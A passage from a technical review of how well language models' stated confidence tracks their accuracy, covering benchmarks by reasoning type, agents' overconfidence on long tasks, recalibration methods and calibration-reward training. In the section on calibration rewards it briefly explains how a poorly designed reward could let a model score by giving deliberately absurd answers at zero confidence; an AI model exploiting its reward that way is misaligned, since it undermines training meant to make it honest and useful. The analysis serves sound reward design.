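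Errors were easier to predict on recall tasks than on reasoning tasks. Among the reasoning tasks, errors were easier to predict on the easier ones, but the type of reasoning (deductive, causal, analogical or mathematical) made no detectable difference. The analysis could have missed a modest difference between, say, causal and deductive reasoning, because the 38 tasks were spread over six categories, with few in each, and the three models that sorted them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

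Confidence was rarely the best predictor of failure. The best of the seven ratings beat it by 7 to 10 percentage points of AUROC on average, depending on how hard the tasks were and whether the models were proprietary. This somewhat overstates the margin, because the best rating was picked after the results were known. Effort was usually the best predictor on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability did better on recall. This makes sense because retrieving a wrong fact need not take more effort than retrieving the right one.

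Effort ratings also showed less over-optimism than confidence. This finding depends on how the researchers rescaled the ratings, since an effort rating of 7 out of 10 is not a probability.

The researchers also let the models decline hard questions after reflecting on their rating of either confidence or effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35.2% after reflecting on confidence and 39.4% after reflecting on effort. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed (52.4%, 52.8% and 53.0%), and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse after reflecting on effort than on confidence.

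An effort rating takes only a few extra words, so it is worth collecting on reasoning tasks. But a team needs answers already marked right or wrong to make good use of it. Averaging the seven ratings gave a lower AUROC than confidence alone, while a combination fitted to marked answers gave a higher one.

### Confidence before and after solving

*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, October 2026) tested only two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measured calibration as well as discrimination. The models worked on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics questions from an online forum and 400 logic riddles. Before attempting each problem, the model gave the probability that it would solve it. It then attempted the problem, and finally saw its own answer and gave the probability that the answer was right.

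| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.203 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.366 | 0.330 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.469 | 0.313 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
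| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.456 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

The 95% margins of error are about 0.02 to 0.06 for ECE and 0.05 to 0.09 for AUROC.

Confidence ratings usually tracked correctness better when models gave them after solving a problem rather than before. The difference was clearest for Claude on mathematics. Its advance ratings were no better than chance at separating problems it would solve from problems it would not, while its ratings afterward had an AUROC of 0.791. On trivia, the second rating added little. An advance rating is still useful for deciding whether to send a problem to the model at all, but once the model has answered, a second rating takes only one short query.

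Claude's results on logic are the exception. Its ECE rose from 0.341 before it answered the riddles to 0.472 afterwards, well outside the margins of error. Its AUROC also fell, though less clearly. Kale suggests that writing out a long chain of reasoning can create false certainty, which is plausible. But the experiment also capped each response at 450 tokens, which is short for a hard riddle. If the cap cut off some solutions, the models would have looked less accurate than they are, and the logic and mathematics figures would overstate their miscalibration.

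Claude's ECE of 0.108 on mathematics and 0.472 on logic is compatible with Bhattacharyya and colleagues' finding that the subtype of reasoning does not matter, because they based that finding on AUROC, which measures discrimination, not calibration. In Kale's table, the AUROCs for mathematics and logic after solving are within the margins of error of each other for both models. A team could therefore expect ranking answers by confidence to work about equally well in both subjects, but it would need to correct the confidence scores separately for each subject before treating them as probabilities.

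The two studies are harder to reconcile on recall. Trivia had the lowest AUROC of the three subjects for GPT-5.4 and about the same AUROC as logic for Claude, whereas Bhattacharyya and colleagues found recall errors easier to predict. Their result is an average over 12 models, several of them small, and it uses the most informative rating for each kind of task instead of confidence alone. It seems safer to treat the advantage of recall as a tendency than to expect it from a particular model.

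### Obscure and unknowable facts

When models recall facts, their confidence is less reliable on obscure ones than on famous ones. Kale had the English trivia questions translated into Marathi, a language spoken mainly in western India, and ECE changed by at most 0.051. But on 201 new questions about local events from Marathi news, the ECE after answering was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the AUROCs were only 0.579 and 0.616. The local questions differed from the trivia in other ways, including how people graded them, so their local content may not explain the whole gap.

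Two annotators sorted 200 of the wrong answers by cause. Confidence was highest for answers with invented facts or misused theorems, averaging 84% before answering and 76% after, and lowest for answers that failed because of faulty reasoning.

Models seem to do better when a question is obviously unanswerable. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 private four-option questions in *Confidence Bench*, running each model three times. Fifty of the questions asked for details such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and the rest covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation and the exact wording of well-known books. On the fifty unanswerable questions, the stronger models tended to report 25% confidence, which is correct for a blind guess, but they guessed right more often than that.

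Overall, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always reporting 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models in the test.

The human baseline was one volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, almost level with the best models, despite fewer correct answers (70.5%, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). A fairer comparison is with the score each would have earned by stating their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Varying their confidence between questions improved on that score by 0.103 for the volunteer, 0.079 for Claude and 0.040 for Gemini.

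This result is encouraging for people, but it comes from one volunteer. Some of the volunteer's advantage may also have come from recognising the type of question. The volunteer got 92% of the spatial questions right and 28% of the unknowable ones, so simply being more confident on the spatial questions would have given good discrimination overall, even with no ability to distinguish right from wrong answers within either group. The same caution applies to any AUROC computed over a mixture of question types.

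### The hard-easy effect

Calibration is difficult to compare across kinds of reasoning because some test sets are harder than others, and difficulty itself affects calibration. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and Michael and colleagues found the same in the 11 models they tested, all from 2024 and 2025. The models were overconfident by 9 points on average, but this varied widely. They were overconfident on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6% accuracy. Nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

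That comparison cannot separate difficulty from subject, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables provide the true probability for every guess.

With a margin of one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5% when it was 92.0%. The true probability thus rose by 82 points while confidence rose by only 46. A straight line through those two results is

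confidence ≈ 29% + 0.56 × accuracy.

On this line, confidence equals accuracy at about 66%. The models are overconfident below that point and underconfident above it. The exact numbers apply only to these models on this task, but any judge whose confidence responds too weakly to difficulty will show the same pattern.

The average also hides large differences between models. The researchers measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence keeps pace and 1 means that it does not respond at all. The five reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 0.17, and the six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 was at 0.996, so its confidence hardly moved as the questions became harder. (Whether longer reasoning itself improves calibration is a matter for the next section.)

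A high ECE on logic questions may not be due to the logic itself. Kale did not match the riddles to the trivia for difficulty, and harder trivia might have produced similar overconfidence.

### Mathematics, from arithmetic to open problems

Calibration can vary widely within one kind of reasoning, such as mathematics. Nearly all the models in ConfidenceBench were accurate and well calibrated on its calculations, such as multiplying a digit of one square root by another square root. On the forum questions in Kale's study, the expected calibration error after solving was 0.108 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.315 for GPT-5.4. Miscalibration was even larger on open research problems.

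*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra could predict which conjectures it would settle in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces using calculus. On August 12, the model listed 100 conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions, with a probability for each. It worked on them until September 1. The researchers set aside 13, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or because the wording was faulty.

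The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems (10.3%). Its average estimate had been 61.7%, or about 54 problems. Its expected calibration error was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by reporting 50% for every problem.

| Probability the model gave | Problems | Average probability | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
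| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

Selecting problems by the model's own high estimates exaggerates its overconfidence. If the estimates are noisy, many of the selected problems will be ones whose estimates happened to be too high. A list drawn up by mathematicians would probably have shown a smaller gap. But selection seems unlikely to account for a gap of 51 points, and the researchers describe a more direct cause. The model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as if it were nearly a proof. The problem it rated at 90%, for instance, reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

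The estimates were still useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with an estimated probability of at least 75% (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, but this is very uncertain because there were only nine successes. A rough 95% interval is 0.5 to 0.9.

### Forecasting

In forecasting, even perfect reasoning leaves the outcome uncertain. Suppose the favourite in every football match had a 60% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster would report 60% each time and have an AUROC of 0.5. In forecasting, a low AUROC is therefore weaker evidence of a fault than it is in mathematics, and calibration deserves more attention.

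There is little evidence on current models. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which frontier models were overconfident on 300 questions from Kalshi, a prediction market. Most of the models scored worse than someone who always quoted the base rate. These results may not apply to models released since.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compares four models' forecasts for all 104 matches of the tournament, whose results the models could not have seen in training. The models made much the same predictions, and no model beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

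### Clinical diagnosis

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, compared examination questions with diagnosis within one medical specialty. In October 2026 they gave nine model set-ups 172 rheumatology questions from the Spanish examination for specialist training. The same set-ups also read 52 case descriptions, mostly published reports of rare diseases and conditions that resemble them, and chose from lists of up to 18 candidate diagnoses.

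GPT-6 Sol is a general language model that wrote out a probability for each option. Jev 1.13 and Microsoft-Decision-1 are System One models, a new class that returns a probability for each allowed answer without generating text. GPT-6 Luna answered in the same way. The table shows four of the set-ups, with the examination questions in English.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Answers at 90% or more | Share of those right |
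| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol, examination | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.014 | 170 of 172 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Sol, cases | 76.9% | 81.4% | 0.074 | 23 of 52 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna, examination | 97.7% | 91.4% | 0.062 | 127 of 172 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna, cases | 63.5% | 70.3% | 0.113 | 22 of 52 | 95.5% |
| Jev 1.13, examination | 91.9% | 91.9% | 0.010 | 132 of 172 | 98.5% |
| Jev 1.13, cases | 50.0% | 65.9% | 0.174 | 13 of 52 | 84.6% |
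| Microsoft-Decision-1, examination | 86.0% | 93.4% | 0.073 | 138 of 172 | 95.7% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, cases | 40.4% | 73.0% | 0.331 | 15 of 52 | 73.3% |

Jev's results show most clearly the risk of relying on examination scores. Its calibration on the examination was almost perfect, but its confidence on the cases was 16 points too high. GPT-6 Luna was underconfident on the examination and overconfident on the cases, as the hard-easy effect would predict. GPT-6 Sol's calibration held up best. All 23 of its high-confidence diagnoses were right, although with so few cases its true accuracy at that level could be as low as 86%. On the cases, confidence distinguished correct from incorrect diagnoses well for GPT-6 Luna (AUROC 0.876) and GPT-6 Sol (0.872), and less well for Jev (0.737).

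In another 18 cases, the list did not contain the correct diagnosis. Six of the nine set-ups still gave at least one of the listed diagnoses a probability of 90% or more. The researchers then added "None of the above" to every list. GPT-6 Sol never chose it, and GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 4 of the 18 cases. Offering that option is still sensible, but a doctor who suspects a disease missing from the list should not treat the model's choice of a listed diagnosis as evidence against it.

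These results are more favourable than those of the clinic study described earlier, which found no association between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A written case presents the relevant findings in order, while the system in the clinic had to obtain them through conversation. The case reports were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

### Long multi-step tasks

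Overconfidence can persist when a question requires several look-ups. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six flagship models in September 2026 on 41 finance questions, each run three times. The models had to find and combine facts from a folder of invented company documents, most of them irrelevant to the question. Accuracy was 92% to 100% on questions that needed two linked look-ups, but on those that needed five, it ranged from 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 71% for Claude Fable 5.

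GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. Those answers averaged 98.4% confidence, but only 81.4% were right. Fable 5 varied its confidence more. Its answers at 90% or more averaged 93.5% confidence, and 88.9% were right. Of its answers with 80% to 89% confidence, 65.4% were right.

Across the six models, 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Under revised grading, the share fell to about half. Sánchez, who works for a company, was the only author and also did the human review of the grading. The evidence that confident errors persist is therefore stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

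For an agent that works for dozens of steps, how well confidence tracks correctness also depends on when it is measured. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, recorded confidence at every step for five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The models attempted each of 646 difficult questions eight times, and the questions required web searches. Confidence at the final step distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

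This seems to be because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-find information, agents switched at least once in 87% of runs, and their confidence in an abandoned search is a poor predictor of whether the next one will succeed. Confidence was barely correlated with success before the last switch, but the correlation grew with each step afterwards. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting a run finish and using the agent's final confidence to decide whether to start again.

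A user also cannot work out the chance that a whole task succeeds from the agent's confidence in each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in it. The agent is perfectly calibrated at each step, but the share of runs without errors depends on how the errors are spread across runs. If errors are independent, about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰) have no errors. If the errors all fall in the same runs, 95% have none. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, the 20 error rates of 5% add up to 100%, so every run contains an error and none succeeds.

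In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared each step that agents took in ALFWorld, a simulated household where they carry out chores, with an expert planner's route. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors through step 20, but 62% were. Errors tended to cluster in the same runs.

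At every step, the agents also estimated the probability that the whole task would succeed. The table shows that probability minus the actual success rate, in percentage points, so positive numbers mean overconfidence. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles.

| Model | Task | Runs | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
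| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 300 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 300 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 512 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ALFWorld | 416 | +30 | +83 |

All four models became more overconfident as their runs went on, though the late figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro rests on only 13 readings. Successful runs tend to end early, so a run still going after many steps will probably fail, and the agents did not lower their estimates enough to reflect this. Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the HotpotQA runs that took three steps and in 13% of those that reached the limit of six.

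The number of steps a model had taken sometimes predicted the outcome better than its stated probability of success. On ALFWorld, step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.533 for stated probability. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, so a higher stated probability tended to accompany failure. On HotpotQA, though, step count barely predicted whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would succeed, and the model's stated probability ranked the runs better. The low AUROCs for stated probability are compatible with the 0.85 found by Li and colleagues, because they pool readings from the whole run and come from much smaller models.

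*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the outcomes of whole tasks can make a weak agent's confidence reliable early in a task. If an agent hasn't had this training, the person supervising it should give little weight to its confidence until it has finished.

### Results by kind of reasoning

Figures in the table are for confidence given after answering, unless otherwise noted. They come from different questions and models, so small differences between rows mean little.

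| Kind of reasoning | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) | How firm the evidence is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual recall | ECE 0.077 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.194 for GPT-5.4 on trivia; 0.255 and 0.287 on local Marathi facts (October 2026) | 0.703 and 0.606 on trivia; 0.616 and 0.579 on local facts | Fairly firm for trivia, with 750 questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues and Kale disagree on whether recall errors are easier to predict |
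| Deduction | ECE 0.472 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.286 for GPT-5.4 (October 2026) | 0.695 and 0.690 | Moderate: 400 riddles, but only two models and a tight limit on response length |
| Mathematics | ECE 0.108 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.315 for GPT-5.4 on forum questions (October 2026); 0.513 for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems, before solving (November 2026) | 0.791 and 0.751; 0.714 on open problems | Moderate for forum questions. Weak for open problems, because the model chose them and solved only nine |
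| Causal and analogical reasoning | Unknown | No detectable difference from other reasoning across 12 models (May 2026) | Weak: one study with few tasks of each kind |
| Forecasting | Frontier models of 2025 were overconfident; four models differed sharply on the 2026 World Cup | Limited by chance in the outcomes | Weak for current models |
| Clinical diagnosis | ECE 0.074 for GPT-6 Sol, 0.113 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.174 for Jev 1.13 (October 2026) | 0.872, 0.876 and 0.737 | Weak to moderate: Madrid-García and colleagues used only 52 written cases |
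| Long multi-step tasks | Late in a run, overconfident by 29 to 83 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and three small open models (August 2026) | 0.85 at the end and at most 0.60 halfway, for five open-weight models (August 2026) | Firm that early confidence is a poor guide in web research; Lin and colleagues tested calibration on only two kinds of task |

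## Correcting a model's confidence

If a model's answers at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the simplest remedy is to read "95%" as 80%. Recalibration does this for every confidence value the model reports. It requires a record of past answers but no access to the model's weights. Training the model to report better confidence is more ambitious and requires that access.

### Fitting a correction

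Recalibration takes four steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers, drawn from the kind of work the team will do. For each one, record the model's confidence and whether its answer was right.
2. Set some of the cases aside, often half.
3. Use the rest to fit a curve that turns reported confidence into observed accuracy.
4. Apply the curve, unchanged, to the cases set aside and measure calibration there. The cases used for fitting would make the curve look too good, because it has already adapted to their chance variations.

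Three kinds of curve are common. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the reported confidence by a constant T, which has nothing to do with the temperature setting that controls how random a model's output is. Platt scaling, a form of logistic regression, fits the same kind of straight line as in the first section, with two constants:

log-odds of corrected confidence = a × log-odds of reported confidence + b

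Isotonic regression fits the best series of steps that never goes down, without using a set formula. It does this by merging neighbouring confidence levels, as described earlier for reliability diagrams.

Suppose a hospital has 400 past cases with confirmed diagnoses and uses 200 of them for fitting. The model's confidence was always 95%, 85% or 70%. The last three columns show each confidence level after correction.

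| Reported confidence | Cases | Right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| 85% | 50 | 30 | 66% | 59% | 60% |
| 70% | 50 | 20 | 58% | 41% | 40% |

The best-fitting Platt curve has a = 0.85 and b = −1.10. A report of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, so its corrected log-odds are 0.85 × 2.94 − 1.10 = 1.40, which is 80%. Temperature scaling fits less well because it has only one constant to adjust. With T = 2.12 it would turn 95% into 80%, but it would also turn 70% into 60%, and the model was right only 40% of the time when it reported 70%. The best compromise is T = 2.6.

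Suppose that in the 200 cases set aside, the model was right in 78 of the 100 cases where its confidence was 95%, 29 of the 50 at 85% and 22 of the 50 at 70%. The ECE on these cases is 0.22 without correction, 0.065 with temperature scaling, 0.02 with Platt scaling and 0.025 with isotonic regression.

Temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, because dividing positive log-odds by a positive T leaves them positive. This limits how well it can correct weak models that sound sure of themselves. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 open models on two multiple-choice tests, fitting each correction on 200 questions and checking it on at least 600 others. Temperature scaling reached this limit in eight of the 22 combinations of model and test. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, got only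 22.4% right on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.631 to 0.283, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.060 and isotonic regression to 0.050.

Platt scaling is a sensible default. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on PopQA, a set of factual questions, was 0.568 before correction, 0.302 after temperature scaling, 0.075 after isotonic regression and 0.008 after Platt scaling. Isotonic regression sometimes does better, especially on token probabilities, but the difference is often small. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), swapping one for the other changed ECE by at most 0.03.

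A report of 100% causes a practical problem because its log-odds are infinite. A team can cap reports at, say, 99%, or fit the logistic curve to the confidence itself, as *Pinocchio* (2026) does.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that 50 marked answers were enough to improve calibration substantially on three sets of mathematics problems. The hardest set needed the fewest, because confident errors reveal overconfidence and a small random sample from an easy set contains few of them. But 50 answers leave the correction at any one confidence level uncertain. If 8 of 10 answers given with 95% confidence were right, the true accuracy at that level could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If 80 of 100 were right, the range would narrow to between 71% and 87%.

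A similar method works for numerical estimates. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked, each with a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The ranges actually contained it 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The researchers used 30% of the answers to calculate how much wider the ranges needed to be to contain the true value 95% of the time, then widened the remaining ranges by the same factor. If that factor were three, an estimate of 25 with a range of 20 to 30 would get a range of 10 to 40. In most cases, the widened ranges contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

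### What a correction cannot change

A strictly increasing correction never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence, so AUROC stays the same. In the hospital example, AUROC on the cases set aside is 0.67 with or without any of the three corrections.

Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing if its slope, a, is positive. If a is negative, the curve would reverse the order of the confidence levels, and a team should not use it. Ma and colleagues got a value of −0.30 for one model on a dataset where it was right 94% of the time, so there were few errors to fit. Isotonic regression never reverses the order, but it can give two levels the same value, which loses the distinction between them. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five.

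When a model's confidence barely varies, recalibration usually replaces one nearly constant number with another. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave almost all the wrist X-rays described earlier the same confidence, so after recalibration it would report its average accuracy on nearly every image. That would correct its average confidence but wouldn't help anyone find the misread images. Recalibration can do more if the small variations track correctness. If a model reported 91% when right and 90% when wrong, a steep Platt curve could turn that one-point gap into a much larger one.

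Shen's results show that a low ECE can be of little practical use. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of school science questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.051 after Platt scaling, but its AUROC was 0.509, which means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Shen also looked for confidence thresholds above which a model could answer alone, with 95% assurance that its error rate would stay below 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none had one for a 10% limit. A team that finds no such threshold needs a different confidence signal, such as agreement or a probe, or a model that discriminates better.

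### The dispute over longer reasoning

Longer reasoning might give a model better grounds for its confidence, but studies of this seem to contradict each other.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. (The preprint's tables give identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which looks like a copying error. Without Qwen3, the count is 27 of 30.) The gains extended to trivia, where reasoning hardly changed accuracy. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B.

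*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found large gains on reasoning tasks but not on factual questions. The table shows its results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions.

| Model | Training | AIME: ECE | AIME: AUROC | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.695 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
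| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Copied reasoning traces | 0.240 | 0.813 | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.183 | 0.928 | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 0.136 | 0.942 | 0.324 | 0.705 |

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned before answering. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, it raised accuracy slightly but raised ECE much more, and the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

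The results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and Zeng and their colleagues asked whether a model trained to reason is better calibrated than one that isn't, while Mei and colleagues asked whether a reasoning model becomes better calibrated when it reasons for longer. When Yoon and colleagues made their models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait", calibration did not reliably improve either.

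The questions also differed. If a model reports about 90% confidence on every question, its ECE is roughly 90% minus its accuracy. Reasoning that raises accuracy from 60% to 70% then lowers ECE from 0.30 to 0.20, even if the model is no better at recognising its errors. Three of the four models that Mei and colleagues tested come close to this pattern, with a nearly perfect negative correlation between accuracy and ECE. Reasoning can raise accuracy a lot in science and mathematics. When a question depends on an obscure fact that the model never learned, reasoning can produce arguments for a guess but cannot supply the fact.

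That does not explain the improvement on trivia, but those questions were much easier. The Qwen models answered over 70% of TriviaQA correctly, compared with 5% to 7% of SimpleQA. When a model has relevant information, considering alternatives may help it identify doubtful answers. Yoon and colleagues tested this by removing the alternatives and reconsiderations from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, then asking it again for an answer and a confidence. Its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161.

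The choice of measure matters too. On SimpleQA, the three 32-billion-parameter models had almost identical AUROC, so the change in ECE reflected a change in the general level of confidence, which a fitted curve can correct. On AIME, reasoning also improved AUROC, which no fitted curve could have done. The ECE and AUROC figures for SimpleQA cover only the questions each model attempted. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 questions and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 76. On questions both kinds of model attempted, Zeng and colleagues found a smaller gap in ECE, 0.591 against 0.640.

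Results for newer models are mixed. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning in models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, while *QuantSightBench* (2026) reports that it generally improved the ranges models gave for numerical forecasts, though barely for GPT-5.1. The evidence supports switching reasoning on for problems that a model can work out, but not paying for the highest setting to improve calibration. For obscure facts, looking them up is likely to help more. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on how confident climate and health experts are in particular findings. A model with search reached 89.3% accuracy, against 48.7% for reasoning models without it, whose calibration got worse with larger reasoning budgets.

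### Training with a reward for calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that receive a high reward more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a right answer the model was sure of, and a confident error gets the same 0 as an admission of ignorance.

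Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which the model also states a confidence q and loses the squared error of that confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong answer scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

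Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Its expected reward is p minus the expected squared error from the first section, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which simplifies to

expected reward = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to report is therefore q = p, which earns the model p² on average. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, while one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

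Both parts of the reward are necessary. If only the squared error counted, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas the 60% answer would lose 0.24 on average. Replacing the squared error with the logarithmic score, another strictly proper score, would again favour the absurd answer, because the 60% answer would receive 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average and the absurd answer would receive 0. The squared error avoids this because it can never exceed 1, the reward for being right.

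Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant articles removed. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

Recalibration could not have produced the rise in AUROC, but the effect may not be general. Wang, Luo and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained Qwen3-8B with a similar penalty (see the first section). On HotpotQA, a separate classifier that judged the ordinary model's answers did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On mathematics, its AUROC was higher than RLCR's (0.78 against 0.67). However, the classifier requires running a second large model.

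### When training on one subject does not carry over to another

RLCR's gains shrink on unfamiliar questions. The model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets. That was much better than the 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning, but seven times the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA.

In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) reported a much larger failure. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on about 14,000 mathematics problems. After training, its ECE was 0.080 on AMC, another mathematics competition, but 0.730 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Its ECE on Natural Questions had been 0.873 before training, so only a little of the improvement carried over. The trained model answered 12.6% of these questions correctly, with an average confidence of about 86%.

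Training on facts transferred better to mathematics. After RLCR on factual questions, the ECE of the smaller Qwen3-4B fell from 0.383 to 0.103 on AMC problems and from 0.739 to 0.286 on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

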